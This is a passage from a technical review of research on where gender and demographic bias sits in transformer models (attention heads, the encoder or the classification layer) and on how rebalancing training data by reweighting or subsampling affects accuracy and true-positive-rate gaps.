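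*Toward Localizing and Repairing Bias in Transformer Attention Heads* (Jahan, 2026) found larger effects with a method called ROBIN. ROBIN compares WinoBias sentences that differ only in their gendered pronouns and ranks heads by how sensitive the pronoun's probability is to their attention weights. It leaves the top 20 heads on but removes from their outputs the four directions that change most when the pronoun changes. The table shows the average difference in probability between the two pronouns, in percentage points.

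| Model | Share of heads changed | Gap before | Gap after |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 14% | 45.97 | 19.14 |
| DistilBERT | 28% | 10.78 | 2.51 |
| GPT-2 | 14% | 15.34 | 9.78 |
| DistilGPT-2 | 28% | 14.65 | 6.95 |

Perplexity rose by at most 7.2%. These results do not show that the top 20 heads were special, because Jahan did not test random heads and used WinoBias for both the ranking and the evaluation. The ranking also favours heads that help predict pronouns in general, and the gap can shrink simply because a model becomes worse at predicting both pronouns.

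*Locating Demographic Bias at the Attention-Head Level in CLIP's Vision Encoder* (Yasser, Phunjanna and colleagues, 2026) found that neutralising 4 of 384 heads in an image model raised the share of female doctors recognised as doctors from 13.4% to 29.6% but lowered accuracy for nurses by 5.4 points. Neutralising random heads from the same layers did not change overall gender bias on average.

### Changing the training data

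Chandna and colleagues also tested whether the important connections stay the same when the training data change. They fine-tuned all three of their models on deliberately one-sided text, which had positive words for every nationality, and on Shakespeare, which is unrelated to the test prompts. They then scored the connections again with prompts such as "Afghan people are so" and compared the top connections before and after fine-tuning.

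Both kinds of text noticeably changed which connections were important in all three models. The paper describes the models' bias as unchanged by the Shakespeare text, so connections can become more or less important without any change in bias. This result also suggests that further training on any text might change which connections are important. Without the Shakespeare text for comparison, the changes after training on the one-sided text could have looked like evidence that imbalance had moved the bias.

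To attribute the change to imbalance, researchers would need to show that one-sided text changes which connections are found more than unrelated text does. They would also need to know how much two runs on the same text differ, but Chandna and colleagues report no repeated runs. Suppose two runs on the same text shared 250 of their top 400 connections, and a run on one-sided text shared 240 with a run on balanced text. Imbalance would then explain very little of the change. Two random sets of 400 from GPT-2 Small's 32,491 connections would share about 5 (400²/32,491), so even a low overlap can be far above chance.

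Comparing lists of top connections can also exaggerate a change. A connection that falls from 390th to 410th place drops out of the top 400, though its importance has hardly changed. A more direct test would be to remove the original connections from the fine-tuned model and see whether its bias still falls.

The one-sided text also differs from the skew in occupation data. If every nationality appears with positive words, there is extreme class imbalance but no within-class skew, because nationality does not predict whether the words are positive. Elsewhere the paper describes the text as positive about nationalities the model had treated negatively, and negative about those it had treated positively. That would create a new link between nationality and sentiment, so it would be a different test. The comparison before and after fine-tuning used only nationality prompts, so it does not show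 what would happen with gender.

### Changing the test sentences

The important components can also change with the prompts when the model stays the same. In Chandna and colleagues' experiments, the connections for nationality barely overlapped with those for gender. Adding "As expected," before "Afghan people are so" hardly changes the meaning, but it left little overlap with the original connections. Surprisingly, the overlap for gender was substantial between the "scolded" prompts and a version in which the doctor "did a miracle, and everyone praised", even though these prompts differ more in meaning.

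The composition of the prompt sets may partly explain this. The researchers divided the nationalities by whether the model's likely next words were mostly positive or mostly negative. With the added words, the positive set grew from 92 to 141 of the 224 nationalities in GPT-2 Small and shrank from 139 to 69 in GPT-2 Large. The nationality rankings therefore compared different nationalities as well as different wordings. In GPT-2 Small, the set of male-biased professions hardly changed, going from 293 to 291 of 320. Llama-2 had 216 positive nationalities both times, so it is a cleaner test of the wording.

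Studies of GPT-2 also differ on where its bias is. For D'Souza, the table gives the layer with the largest share of the 200 neurons that responded most selectively to stereotypes.

| Study | Test text | Component | Main location |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vig and colleagues | WinoBias and Winogender | Heads | Middle layers |
| Chintam and colleagues | "The nurse said that" | Heads | Last four layers |
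| Chandna and colleagues | Professions and nationalities | Connections | Layers 3 to 7 of 12 |
| D'Souza | StereoSet | Neurons in heads | Layer 1 |
| D'Souza | StereoSet | Feed-forward outputs | Layer 5 |

Chintam and colleagues suggest that their result differs from that of Vig and colleagues because of the test text. The methods and components also differ, so we can't tell from the table how much the text contributed. Applying one method to several texts would give a cleaner comparison.

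Interventions based on one test often fail to improve results on another. Chintam and colleagues fine-tuned selected parts of GPT-2 on text with equal numbers of masculine and feminine pronouns, repeating each run with five seeds. The table shows the average improvement in the stereotype score, with statistically significant changes in bold.

| Part fine-tuned | CrowS-Pairs | WinoBias |
|---|---|---|
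| 10 heads chosen by swapping activations | **3.5%** | 1.4% |
| 10 heads chosen by the learned method | **4.8%** | 0.9% |
| 10 random heads | −0.2% | 1.9% |
| Attention in the last four layers | −0.2% | **4.2%** |

The chosen heads helped on CrowS-Pairs but did no better than random heads on WinoBias. Similarly, ROBIN narrowed the WinoBias gap, but BERT's preference for stereotypical sentences on StereoSet rose from 54.75% to 55.75%. In another test in *Bias A-head?*, switching off BERT's top ten heads reduced the association of gender with mathematics and the arts from 1.23 to 0.86, but the association of gender with career and family stayed at 1.39.

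None of these interventions was tested on predicting occupations from biographies, which reverses the task. In "The nurse said that", the model predicts a pronoun from an occupation, and attention heads have to move information from "nurse" to the end of the sentence. A biography may contain a name, several pronouns and a word such as "husband", all of which can influence the predicted occupation. A few heads could be essential for the short sentence and much less important for the biography.

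### The make-up of the probing data

A skewed set of test sentences can change the ranking of heads even if the model and method stay the same. Suppose head A changes the pronoun probability by 0.20 for stereotypically female jobs and has no effect for male ones, while head B changes it by 0.05 for male jobs only. The table shows their average effects for two sets of prompts, one with the same split as Chandna and colleagues' set for GPT-2 Small.

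| Prompts | Head A | Head B |
|---|---|---|
| 293 male jobs, 27 female jobs | 0.017 | 0.046 |
| 160 male jobs, 160 female jobs | 0.100 | 0.025 |

Head B appears more biased in the skewed set, and head A in the balanced one. Chandna and colleagues avoided this reversal by scoring the male and female prompts separately. But their female ranking uses only 27 prompts, compared with 293 for the male ranking. If individual prompts vary equally in both groups, the female ranking's random errors are about 3.3 times as large (√(293/27)).

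D'Souza's results show a similar effect in real data. StereoSet has many more sentences about race and professions than about gender and religion, and the 200 most selective neurons are split among the categories in similar proportions.

| Category | Share of sentences | Share of top neurons in heads | Share of top feed-forward outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 46% | 48% | 38% |
| Profession | 38% | 38% | 45% |
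| Gender | 12% | 10% | 14% |
| Religion | 4% | 4% | 3% |

D'Souza attributes the low number of gender neurons to the small number of gender sentences, which offer fewer chances to find an extreme value. The neuron counts are therefore a poor measure of how much of GPT-2 is devoted to each kind of stereotype. Hossain, Raj and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Inclusive Language Models*, reduced this problem by using equal numbers of questions from nine demographic categories to choose heads. The groups within a category can still be unequally represented, for example if it has more questions about women than about men.

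### Can the findings be reconciled?

Part of the disagreement comes from comparing pretrained models with fine-tuned ones. In *Gender Encoding Patterns in Pretrained Language Model Representations*, Zakizadeh and Pilehvar (2025) used Bias in Bios to measure how easily a probe could read gender from each layer. Gender was easiest to read from the last layer of pretrained BERT and RoBERTa, but fine-tuning the models to predict occupations made it much harder to read, especially from the last layers. A layer that stands out in a pretrained model may therefore not stand out after fine-tuning, which fits Leteno and colleagues' result.

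The biographies in this experiment kept their natural gender imbalance across occupations, so the probe could partly infer gender from occupation. This inference cannot easily explain the drop, because fine-tuning should make occupation easier for the probe to detect.

Another part comes from Leteno and colleagues switching off one head in every layer at once, which can hide differences between single heads. If the 45 heads with positive scores in *Bias A-head?* were spread evenly, each group of 12 heads would contain about four of them and eight others. If the positions of the three top heads were random, all three would fall into the same group only about once in 185 times.

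Grouping does not explain why different heads stood out each time Leteno and colleagues repeated the fine-tuning. The variation could be due to chance, because the test groups were small, or fine-tuning may really change which heads matter, as the Shakespeare experiment suggests. The studies that report concentrated bias mostly examined a single released version of each pretrained model, so they cannot show whether pretraining the same model again would put the bias in the same heads.

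### What a study must hold constant

The studies differ in how well they guard against chance and skewed test data.

| Study | Random comparison | Repeated runs | Balance of the test data |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Bias A-head?* | Random heads | None reported | Paired male and female words |
| Chintam and colleagues | Random heads | Five seeds for fine-tuning | Balance of male and female jobs not reported |
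| Chandna and colleagues | None reported | None reported | Mostly male-biased professions |
| D'Souza | Random neurons, for the probe only | None reported | Few gender sentences |
| Jahan | None | Three seeds, same models | Each sentence with both pronouns |
| Zakizadeh and Pilehvar | Models with random weights | None reported | Natural skew |

To show that imbalance moved bias to another component, a study would have to fine-tune the same pretrained model on balanced and skewed data with the same number of examples per label. It would need several samples of people and several seeds for each condition. A third condition, with equally few women and men in each label, would help separate the effect of skew from the effect of having few examples of one gender.

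The method for locating bias, the number of components selected and the test texts would have to stay the same throughout. The test texts should have equal numbers of women and men in each occupation. One half of the texts should be used to choose the components and the other half to measure the effect of removing them. Removing random components from the same layers would show whether removing the chosen ones has a larger effect.

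The result to report is then

shift = average overlap between runs in the same condition − average overlap between runs in different conditions

A shift near zero means that balanced and skewed training differ no more than two runs on the same kind of data do. Researchers can test a larger shift by reassigning the runs to the two conditions in every possible way and recalculating the shift each time. With three runs per condition, there are only 10 distinct ways to divide them, so even the most extreme result would occur by chance 10% of the time. Four runs per condition give 35 divisions and lower that chance to 3%, and five give 126 and lower it to 0.8%.

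## Whether the bias sits in the encoder or in the classification layer

Attention heads are all in the encoder. The classification layer that follows it has only about 21,500 weights, in a model of more than 100 million. If most of the bias is in this last layer, developers can correct it with little compute by retraining the layer on balanced data. If the encoder is biased, the bias may reappear in every classifier that developers build on it.

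Orgad, Goldfarb-Tarrant and Belinkov (2022), in *How Gender Debiasing Affects Internal Model Representations, and Why It Matters*, examined the encoder and the classification layer separately. They fine-tuned RoBERTa on four versions of Bias in Bios: the original, a subsampled version, an oversampled version, and one with first names and words such as "she" and "husband" removed. They trained ten models on each version, with different random seeds, and tested them all on biographies with equal numbers of women and men in every occupation.

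### Measuring gender extractability

Orgad and colleagues trained a probe to predict gender from the summary vector to measure how much gender information the encoder passes on. They scored the probe by compression rather than accuracy.

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, showed that a probe's accuracy can mislead. They trained one probe to predict each word's part of speech from a language model's vectors, and another to predict a tag randomly assigned to each word. At the lowest layer, the probe for the random tags was more accurate (96.3% compared with 93.7%), because a probe can memorise which word has which tag.

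Their alternative also counts the effort of learning. Imagine that one person knows everyone's gender and another has only the vectors. The first person sends the genders in blocks, using as few bits as possible:

1. The first block costs one bit per person, because neither side has a trained probe yet.
2. Both sides train the same probe on the genders sent so far.
3. The sender uses the probe's predictions to shorten the next block. A person whose true gender the probe gives a probability of 0.9 costs 0.15 bits, a probability of 0.5 costs 1 bit, and a confident mistake with a probability of 0.01 costs 6.6 bits.
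4. They repeat steps 2 and 3 until all the genders have arrived.

For n people, with n₁ in the first block,

code length = n₁ − Σ log₂ P(true gender | vector)

compression = n / code length

where the sum covers everyone after the first block. A compression of 1 means that the vectors do not help. A high score requires a probe that learns gender from few examples, which is possible only if the vectors encode it in a simple way. By this measure, the random tags were harder to learn, since they needed 302 kilobits compared with 173 for the parts of speech.

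Orgad and colleagues put 2% of the people in the first block, so the highest possible score was 50. RoBERTa scored 10.12 before fine-tuning and 4.12 after fine-tuning on the original biographies. This agrees with Zakizadeh and Pilehvar's finding that fine-tuning makes gender harder to read. Orgad and colleagues' evidence is stronger because their probing data had equal numbers of women and men in each occupation, so the probe could not infer gender from the job.

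A RoBERTa model with random weights scored 5.61, higher than the fine-tuned model. The random model had learned nothing about gender, but words such as "she" still produced detectable differences in its vectors. A high score therefore shows that gender information is available in the vectors, but doesn't show that the model has learned a stereotype.

### Retraining only the classification layer

Orgad and colleagues froze each fine-tuned encoder, discarded its classification layer and trained a new one on the original, skewed biographies. The table shows the sum of the true positive rate (TPR) gaps before and after this retraining, and the correlation of those gaps with the share of women in the original data. The earlier RoBERTa tests were summarised with the same two measures.

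| Fine-tuning data | Compression | Correlation before | Correlation after | Sum before | Sum after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4.12 | 0.76 | 0.78 | 2.39 | 2.48 |
| Subsampled | 3.57 | 0.32 | 0.70 | 1.60 | 2.16 |
| Oversampled | 8.52 | 0.73 | 0.81 | 2.15 | 2.59 |
| Scrubbed | 1.70 | 0.70 | 0.71 | 2.02 | 1.99 |

Subsampling reduced the correlation by more than half and left accuracy at 86.1%, but compression fell only slightly, and that fall was not statistically significant. When the new classification layer was trained on skewed data, most of the bias returned. Orgad and colleagues call this superficial debiasing, because the outputs had become fairer while the encoder still passed on information about gender. Oversampling made gender about twice as easy to extract and hardly changed the correlation.

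In a further experiment, Orgad and colleagues kept the pretrained RoBERTa encoder fixed and trained only a classification layer on it, using five seeds. The correlation was 0.84 with the original data and 0.16 with the subsampled data. The encoder was identical in both cases, so the whole difference came from the classification layer.

A single layer can do this because its weights determine how much each piece of information in the vector counts. When the layer is trained on balanced data, gender no longer helps predict the occupation, so the layer can ignore gender even if the vector encodes it clearly.

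Combining the experiments gives the following correlations:

| Encoder | Last layer trained on original data | Last layer trained on subsampled data |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained only | 0.84 | 0.16 |
| Fine-tuned on original data | 0.78 | Not tested |
| Fine-tuned on subsampled data | 0.70 | 0.32 |

Changing the last layer's data moved the correlation by 0.38 or 0.68, while changing the encoder moved it by at most 0.16. Balance therefore mostly affected the last layer.

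The encoder mattered more for the size of the gaps. With a last layer trained on the original data, the gaps summed to 3.09 for the pretrained encoder, 2.48 for the encoder fine-tuned on the original data and 2.16 for the encoder fine-tuned on subsampled data. Part of the first drop may reflect an improvement in accuracy, which was 82.4% without fine-tuning. But the drop from 2.48 to 2.16 suggests that balanced fine-tuning also changed the encoder somewhat.

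### Alternative readings of the result

The retraining test deliberately trains a new classification layer on skewed data. If the encoder preserves gender information, even neutrally, the new layer can learn the gender split in that data. The return of the bias therefore does not show hidden unfairness in the subsampled model, whose correlation is 0.32 with its original classification layer. The result is mainly a warning for developers who reuse the encoder for another task and train a new layer on skewed data.

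Scrubbing hardly reduced the correlation, so retraining had little to restore. This makes the scrubbed model weaker evidence for the pattern Orgad and colleagues point out, that its bias increased least after retraining, as its low compression would predict. After retraining, the scrubbed and subsampled models had almost the same correlation (0.71 and 0.70), although gender was about twice as easy to extract from the subsampled model. The scrubbed model did have the smaller sum of gaps.

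Some of the scrubbed model's low compression may come from the texts rather than the encoder. A probe predicted gender correctly for 68.8% of people after scrubbing and 90.7% on the original data. De-Arteaga and colleagues' recurrent network reached almost the same accuracy, 68.2%, using only scrubbed biographies. If the probe's test biographies were also scrubbed, an encoder that had lost no gender information could have scored about the same.

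Compression explained 5% of the variation in the sum of true positive rate gaps before retraining and 45% after. For DeBERTa, a related encoder, it explained 0% before and 20% after. These increases fit the idea that extractable gender is a risk that becomes actual bias only when the last layer uses it. But for the sum of false positive rate gaps, the share explained fell from 35% to 5%.

The encoder can change more in other tasks. Orgad and colleagues also trained RoBERTa to link pronouns to people, adding a copy of each training example with male words replaced by female ones. On WinoBias, this reduced the difference in performance between stereotypical sentences and others from 6.6 to 2.3 points. After they retrained the classifier on the original data, the difference rose only to 3.7, compared with 6.1 for the model trained without the altered copies. Most of the improvement remained,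 so it must have been in the encoder.

### Balancing only the last layer

Orgad and colleagues did not test one useful combination, an encoder fine-tuned on skewed data with a last layer trained on balanced data. Other researchers have studied this combination, called last-layer retraining, on other datasets. They first train the whole network as usual, then freeze the encoder and train a new last layer on a separate set of data with equal numbers of examples from each group.

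This usually helps the worst-performing group. *Group-robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions* (2025) summarises the evidence that ordinary training gives the encoder adequate features for every group, including small ones, but that the last layer relies too heavily on misleading clues.

Some earlier studies had found that retraining helped even when the separate data were as imbalanced as the original. Hill and colleagues first suspected that this happened because training pulls the vectors of each class towards an average dominated by the larger group, and a layer trained on new examples would escape this effect. Their experiments on two text and two image datasets did not support this explanation. Retraining gave no improvement when the new data had the same group balance as the old data, but a large improvement when the balance was better.

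One method achieves better balance without knowing anyone's group. It gives each example a weight proportional to

exp(−γ × p) / size of the example's class

where p is the probability that the original model gave to the correct label and γ sets how strongly the method favours difficult examples. If γ is 4, a male nurse with a probability of 0.2 counts about 16 times as much as a female nurse with a probability of 0.9. Hill and colleagues conclude that this method works mainly because the examples that the model gets wrong tend to come from the smaller groups.

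These results support the view that balance in the last layer matters a great deal. However, the text experiments used BERT to classify toxic comments and sentence pairs, with only two or three labels. A last layer that classifies 28 occupations might have too few male paralegals to learn from, even if the encoder represents them well.

### How much bias comes from pretraining

The encoder gets some of its gender information from pretraining, and stereotypes learned at that stage may cause unequal treatment after fine-tuning. Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022) called this the bias transfer hypothesis in *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need* and tested it with RoBERTa on scrubbed biographies and on toxic comments from Wikipedia discussion pages.

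For the biographies, they measured bias before fine-tuning with sentences such as "she is a nurse":

upstream bias = log(p_she / π_she) − log(p_he / π_he)

Here p is the probability of the sentence with that pronoun, and π is the same probability with the occupation hidden, which corrects for how common the pronoun is overall. They then changed the pretrained model in several ways, fine-tuned it, and measured the ratio of women's TPR to men's in each occupation.

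Steed and colleagues changed the model before fine-tuning, which had little effect on the final pattern of bias across occupations. When they started from random weights instead of pretrained ones, accuracy fell from 86.3% to 80.4%, but the pattern was nearly the same as in the ordinary model, with a correlation of 0.93. Removing a gender direction from the word vectors reduced bias before fine-tuning, but the final pattern still had a correlation of 0.96 with the ordinary model's.

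They also fitted a regression:

log(women's TPR / men's TPR) = b × upstream bias + c × share of women + adjustments for the model and the test sentence

Across the pretrained models, a rise of 10 percentage points in an occupation's share of women went with a 6.5% higher TPR ratio. The effect of upstream bias was tiny and in the opposite direction from the hypothesis. In the unmodified model, upstream bias alone explained 3% of the variation, and adding the share of women raised this to 50%.

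The regression is weaker evidence than the experiment with random weights. The unmodified model provides 140 data points, but these come from only 28 occupations, each tested with five sentences. Stereotypes in the pretraining text and the share of women in the biographies also reflect the same society, so a regression can't fully separate their effects.

Pretraining mattered more for toxic comments. When Steed and colleagues removed every comment that mentioned a given identity term from the fine-tuning data, the pretrained model kept nearly the same pattern of bias (a correlation of 0.93 with the original). For a model with random weights, the correlation was 0.09. The pretrained model also labelled the word "gay" on its own as toxic, probably because it had learned the association from abusive uses of the word on the web.

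These results show why it is difficult to say what percentage of the bias comes from pretraining. Skewed biographies produced bias without any pretraining, and pretraining produced bias against identity terms that the fine-tuning data never mentioned. If each source is enough by itself, removing either one leaves much of the bias in place.

*Downstream bias mitigation is all you need* (Baksi, Singh and Joshi, 2024) repeated the study with BERT and again found that bias in the fine-tuning data had a larger effect than upstream bias. Deleting 75 words whose vectors lay close to those of "he" and "she" reduced the gap in every occupation for the pretrained model.

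### Conflicting results on balanced data

Neither Steed and colleagues nor Baksi and colleagues found that equalising the numbers of women and men in each occupation helped. In Steed and colleagues' experiment, the gaps before and after balancing correlated at 0.94. These results seem to contradict the large effect of subsampling that Orgad and colleagues found.

Orgad and colleagues correlated the gaps with the share of women, while Steed and colleagues correlated the gaps with those of the unbalanced model. If balancing had halved every gap, the correlation Steed and colleagues used would still have been 1. This difference in method cannot be the whole explanation, because Steed and colleagues also found that the sizes of the gaps stayed roughly the same.

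Pronouns may explain more of the difference. Steed and colleagues removed them from all the biographies, as did Baksi and colleagues, whereas Orgad and colleagues kept them in the subsampled data. Balanced training makes a model rely less on "she" as a clue to the job, which makes little difference if "she" has already been removed. But balancing should also make a word such as "husband" less useful as a clue, and Baksi and colleagues found that deleting such words helped when balancing did not. An experiment that compared balanced and unbalanced training on both full and scrubbed texts, with the same model and measures, could show how much of the difference pronouns explain.

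### Debiasing that carries over to a new task

Jin, Barbieri and colleagues (2021), in *On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning*, obtained more encouraging results by changing the encoder in advance. They fine-tuned RoBERTa on one dataset using a method to reduce bias, then discarded the classification layer and fine-tuned the encoder with a new one on another dataset, without any such method.

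For hate speech, Jin and colleagues penalised the model for relying on words such as "Muslim" and measured how much false positive rates differed between sentences that mentioned different groups. For gender, they trained the encoder so that a second classifier could not predict gender from the encoder's vectors, and measured the performance gap on WinoBias. Lower scores are better on both measures. Gab and Stormfront are online forums from which other researchers had collected hate speech.

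| First dataset → second dataset | Second dataset only | Both, no bias reduction | Both, bias reduction on the first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gab → other Gab posts | 21.5 | 17.7 | 10.0 |
| Stormfront → Gab | 20.0 | 14.0 | 12.2 |
| Gab → Stormfront | 11.5 | 8.3 | 6.9 |
| Bias in Bios → linking pronouns | 8.0 | 10.5 | 9.3 |

The benefit carried over most clearly when both datasets contained the same kind of posts. Between different forums, much of the improvement came from the additional training, and the gain from bias reduction was small compared with the variation between runs. For gender, training on biographies first made the bias worse, and the method only partly offset this. For hate speech, reducing bias directly on the second dataset worked better, with scores of about 4 to 5.

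Jin and colleagues also tried freezing the debiased encoder during the second stage. Freezing reduced bias when they moved from Stormfront to Gab, but increased it in two other cases. They suggest that a frozen encoder is less flexible, so the model relies on simple but misleading clues. The increases are further evidence that a new classification layer can introduce bias even when the encoder has been debiased.

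The papers' findings conflict less than their titles suggest. Steed and colleagues mostly altered word vectors without using any task, whereas Jin and colleagues trained the whole encoder on a task similar to the final one. For gender, the attribute both teams studied, neither found that changing the model beforehand reliably reduced the final bias.

Even when debiasing changes the encoder, where researchers find the change depends on how they measure it. Jeoung and Diesner (2022), in *What Changed?*, examined how strongly individual neurons affected a model's choice between "he" and "she". Both debiasing and fine-tuning changed these effects most in the first two layers, whereas Leteno and colleagues had found that repeated fine-tuning runs differed most in the later layers.

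### Larger generative models

A generative model can perform a new task from a prompt alone, without a new classification layer or any change to its weights. Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues (2025), in *Bias after Prompting*, tested whether bias persists in this setting, using versions of Llama 3, Falcon and Mistral with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They gave the models WinoBias sentences and defined

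selection bias = share of times the model picks an occupation with "he" − share with "she"

They computed this for 40 occupations, first from the probabilities the model gave each occupation as a continuation of the text, and then from its answers to multiple-choice questions. The two sets of values correlated at 0.94 or higher in every model. For other attributes, tested with a different set of questions, the correlations were at least 0.99 for socioeconomic status but as low as 0.42 for nationality.

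A high correlation is unsurprising when the weights and sentences are the same, and it does not mean that the amount of bias was unchanged. When Sivakumar and colleagues asked the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 a direct question, the average size of its selection bias fell from 22% to 10%, but the pattern of bias across occupations stayed nearly the same.

Their comparison of models before and after instruction tuning tells us more about pretraining, because instruction tuning does change the weights. The correlation between bias before and after tuning was 0.99 for Mistral and 0.98 for Falcon. The average size of the bias fell from 41% to 34% in Mistral and from 31% to 29% in Falcon. In these models, the pattern of bias from pretraining persisted much more strongly than Steed and colleagues' results would suggest.

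The type of fine-tuning may explain the difference. Fine-tuning on Bias in Bios exposes a classifier directly to a strong link between gender and occupation, which can replace what the model learned before. Instruction tuning covers many tasks and may contain little that contradicts the earlier associations. Sivakumar and colleagues did not fine-tune their models on biographies, so their results do not show whether a large model would keep its original pattern after training on skewed occupation labels.

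## What rebalancing the training data achieves

Developers can weaken the link between gender and occupation in their training data by discarding some biographies, giving some more weight than others, or adding altered copies. These methods usually narrow the gap in true positive rates (TPRs) without closing it. How much accuracy drops depends on which kind of balance the developers choose and on how many examples the smallest group has.

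### What "balanced" can mean

Han, Baldwin and Cohn (2021), in *Balancing out Bias*, compare several goals:

- **Equal totals:** the whole dataset has as many women as men.
- **Equal groups within each label:** half of the nurses are women and so are half of the surgeons, but the occupations keep their different sizes.
- **Equal pairs:** every combination of label and group is equally common, so there are as many male paralegals as female professors.

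Their own proposal balances the groups only within the label that brings an advantage, such as "hire". When a model chooses among 28 occupations, they treat every occupation as an advantage for the people who belong to it, so the proposal amounts to balancing the groups within every label.

### Weights and subsamples

Reweighting keeps every biography but multiplies its error by a weight during training. Let n be the number of people, n_g the number in group g, n_y the number with label y, and n_yg the number with both. With G groups and K labels, the weights are

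equal totals: n / (G × n_g)

equal groups within each label: n_y / (G × n_yg)

equal pairs: n / (G × K × n_yg)

The table applies them to the first made-up collection of 1,000 biographies, which has four occupations.

| | People | Equal totals | Equal within labels | Equal pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Female professors | 300 | 1.15 | 1.00 | 0.42 |
| Male professors | 300 | 0.88 | 1.00 | 0.42 |
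| Female surgeons | 45 | 1.15 | 3.33 | 2.78 |
| Male surgeons | 255 | 0.88 | 0.59 | 0.49 |
| Female nurses | 72 | 1.15 | 0.56 | 1.74 |
| Male nurses | 8 | 0.88 | 5.00 | 15.63 |
| Female paralegals | 17 | 1.15 | 0.59 | 7.35 |
| Male paralegals | 3 | 0.88 | 3.33 | 41.67 |

Weighting the data so that men and women have equal total weight reduces the influence of the eight male nurses, because men are the majority overall. Weighting it so that each combination of gender and occupation has equal total weight gives the three male paralegals an eighth of the total, so each of them counts 100 times as much as a professor.

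Subsampling reaches the same goals by removing randomly chosen people from the training data. To make the group totals equal, it cuts the larger group to the size of the smaller one. To make the groups equal within each label, it does this separately for each occupation. To make every combination of group and occupation equal, it cuts them all to the size of the smallest.

| People kept | Equal totals | Equal within labels | Equal pairs |
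|---|---|---|---|
| Professors (women, men) | 300, 230 | 300, 300 | 3, 3 |
| Surgeons (women, men) | 45, 196 | 45, 45 | 3, 3 |
| Nurses (women, men) | 72, 6 | 8, 8 | 3, 3 |
| Paralegals (women, men) | 17, 2 | 3, 3 | 3, 3 |
| All | 868 | 712 | 24 |

Subsampling within labels fixes the skew within each class but worsens the imbalance between classes, a side effect that reweighting avoids. Subsampling removes most of the people in strongly skewed occupations and nobody from evenly balanced ones, so nurses fall from 8% of the data to 2% while professors rise from 60% to 84%.

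### Results on biographies

Han and colleagues tested these goals on Bias in Bios. They kept a pretrained BERT encoder fixed, trained a small classifier on its vectors, and ran each method five times. The gap below is in percentage points and combines the occupations' TPR gaps using the same formula as Proskurina and colleagues' score.

| Goal | Method | Training biographies | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
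| None | – | 257,000 | 82.3% | 16.0 |
| Equal totals | Reweighting | 257,000 | 82.3% | 15.6 |
| Equal totals | Subsampling | 237,000 | 82.1% | 15.9 |
| Equal within labels | Reweighting | 257,000 | 75.7% | 13.9 |
| Equal within labels | Subsampling | 37,000 | 79.4% | 9.7 |
| Equal pairs | Reweighting | 257,000 | 74.7% | 7.4 |
| Equal pairs | Subsampling | 5,000 | 66.1% | 10.9 |

Equalizing the gender totals made almost no difference. The totals were already close to even, and equalizing them doesn't remove the skew within each occupation. Equalizing every occupation-gender pair gave the smallest gap with reweighting but the lowest accuracy with subsampling. The rarest pair, female rappers, has only about 90 training biographies, so cutting all 56 pairs to that size leaves about 5,000 biographies.

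Subsampling within labels left only 37,000 biographies, although by the rule described above, professors alone should contribute about 69,000. The loss of 2.9 points may therefore overstate how much this kind of balancing reduces accuracy. The reweighted models also have low accuracy partly because Han and colleagues chose the model with the smallest gap among those above a minimum accuracy.

Shen, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Optimising Equal Opportunity Fairness in Model Training*, repeated the comparison with ten runs per method. Subsampling within labels narrowed the gap from 16.7 to 9.2 points but lowered accuracy from 82.2% to 78.5%. The F-score averaged over occupations fell much further, from 76.0 to 67.7. This average gives rare occupations, such as rapper, the same weight as common ones, such as professor, so performance must have fallen most on the rare occupations, which also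 have the fewest examples to spare.

### Comparison with adversarial training and projection

Other methods leave the data unchanged and try to remove gender from the model's vectors. Adversarial training, which Jin and colleagues used for gender, trains the model so that a second network cannot predict gender from the model's vectors. Projection methods train a linear classifier to predict gender, remove from the vectors the direction the classifier uses, and repeat this many times.

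Both teams compared these methods with balancing on the biographies and on 100,000 tweets with the mood and race labels described earlier. Each mood label has an 80/20 racial split, and the dataset's creators based the race labels on the style of English. Subsampling aims for equal groups within each label, while reweighting aims for equal pairs of label and group. Each table cell gives accuracy, then the gap.

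| Method | Biographies, Han | Biographies, Shen | Tweets, Han | Tweets, Shen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 82.3%, 16.0 | 82.2%, 16.7 | 71.6%, 31.0 | 72.1%, 40.2 |
| Subsampling | 79.4%, 9.7 | 78.5%, 9.2 | 71.9%, 23.2 | 76.2%, 15.0 |
| Reweighting | 74.7%, 7.4 | 76.2%, 8.6 | 74.0%, 21.5 | 76.2%, 14.7 |
| Several adversaries | 81.1%, 12.6 | 79.7%, 16.8 | 74.5%, 18.5 | 74.5%, 30.6 |
| Projection | 70.5%, 6.7 | 79.5%, 13.5 | 68.5%, 33.8 | 72.8%, 36.8 |

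Balancing the training data lowered accuracy on the biographies but raised it on the tweets, probably because of how the test sets were composed. The test biographies had the same gender skew as the unbalanced training data, so a model that used gender gained accuracy. The test tweets had an even racial split within each mood, so a model that used race lost accuracy.

The ranking of the methods is less certain. Adversarial training beat balancing on the tweets in one paper and clearly lost to it in the other, although both papers used the same encoder and the same kind of data. Both teams acknowledge that adversarial training and projection can do better with more tuning. Balancing is certainly faster. For Han and colleagues, ordinary training on the tweets took 35 seconds. Training with several adversaries took about an hour, 109 times as long, while subsampling took half as long as ordinary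 training.

In Han and colleagues' tests on the tweets, combining subsampling with several adversaries reduced the gap to 14.3 points, lower than either method achieved alone.

A weakness of all fixed weights is that they depend only on counts, so they ignore how hard each group is to classify. Shen and colleagues instead add a penalty to the training objective:

loss = average error + λ × Σ |average error for label y and group g − average error for label y|

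where λ sets the strength of the penalty. This raises the weight of whichever group is currently doing worse. On the tweets, it produced the smallest gap, 10.8 points, with 75.0% accuracy. On the biographies, it kept accuracy at 81.5% but left a gap of 12.8. FairBatch, an earlier method that changes how often each group appears as training proceeds, did better there, with 81.8% and 10.8.

### Why dropping data can beat upweighting it

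Reweighting and subsampling to the same goal can teach different things to a network large enough to fit every training example. *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations* (Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2020) explains why. In principle, the two methods should teach a model the same thing, and reweighting uses all the data.

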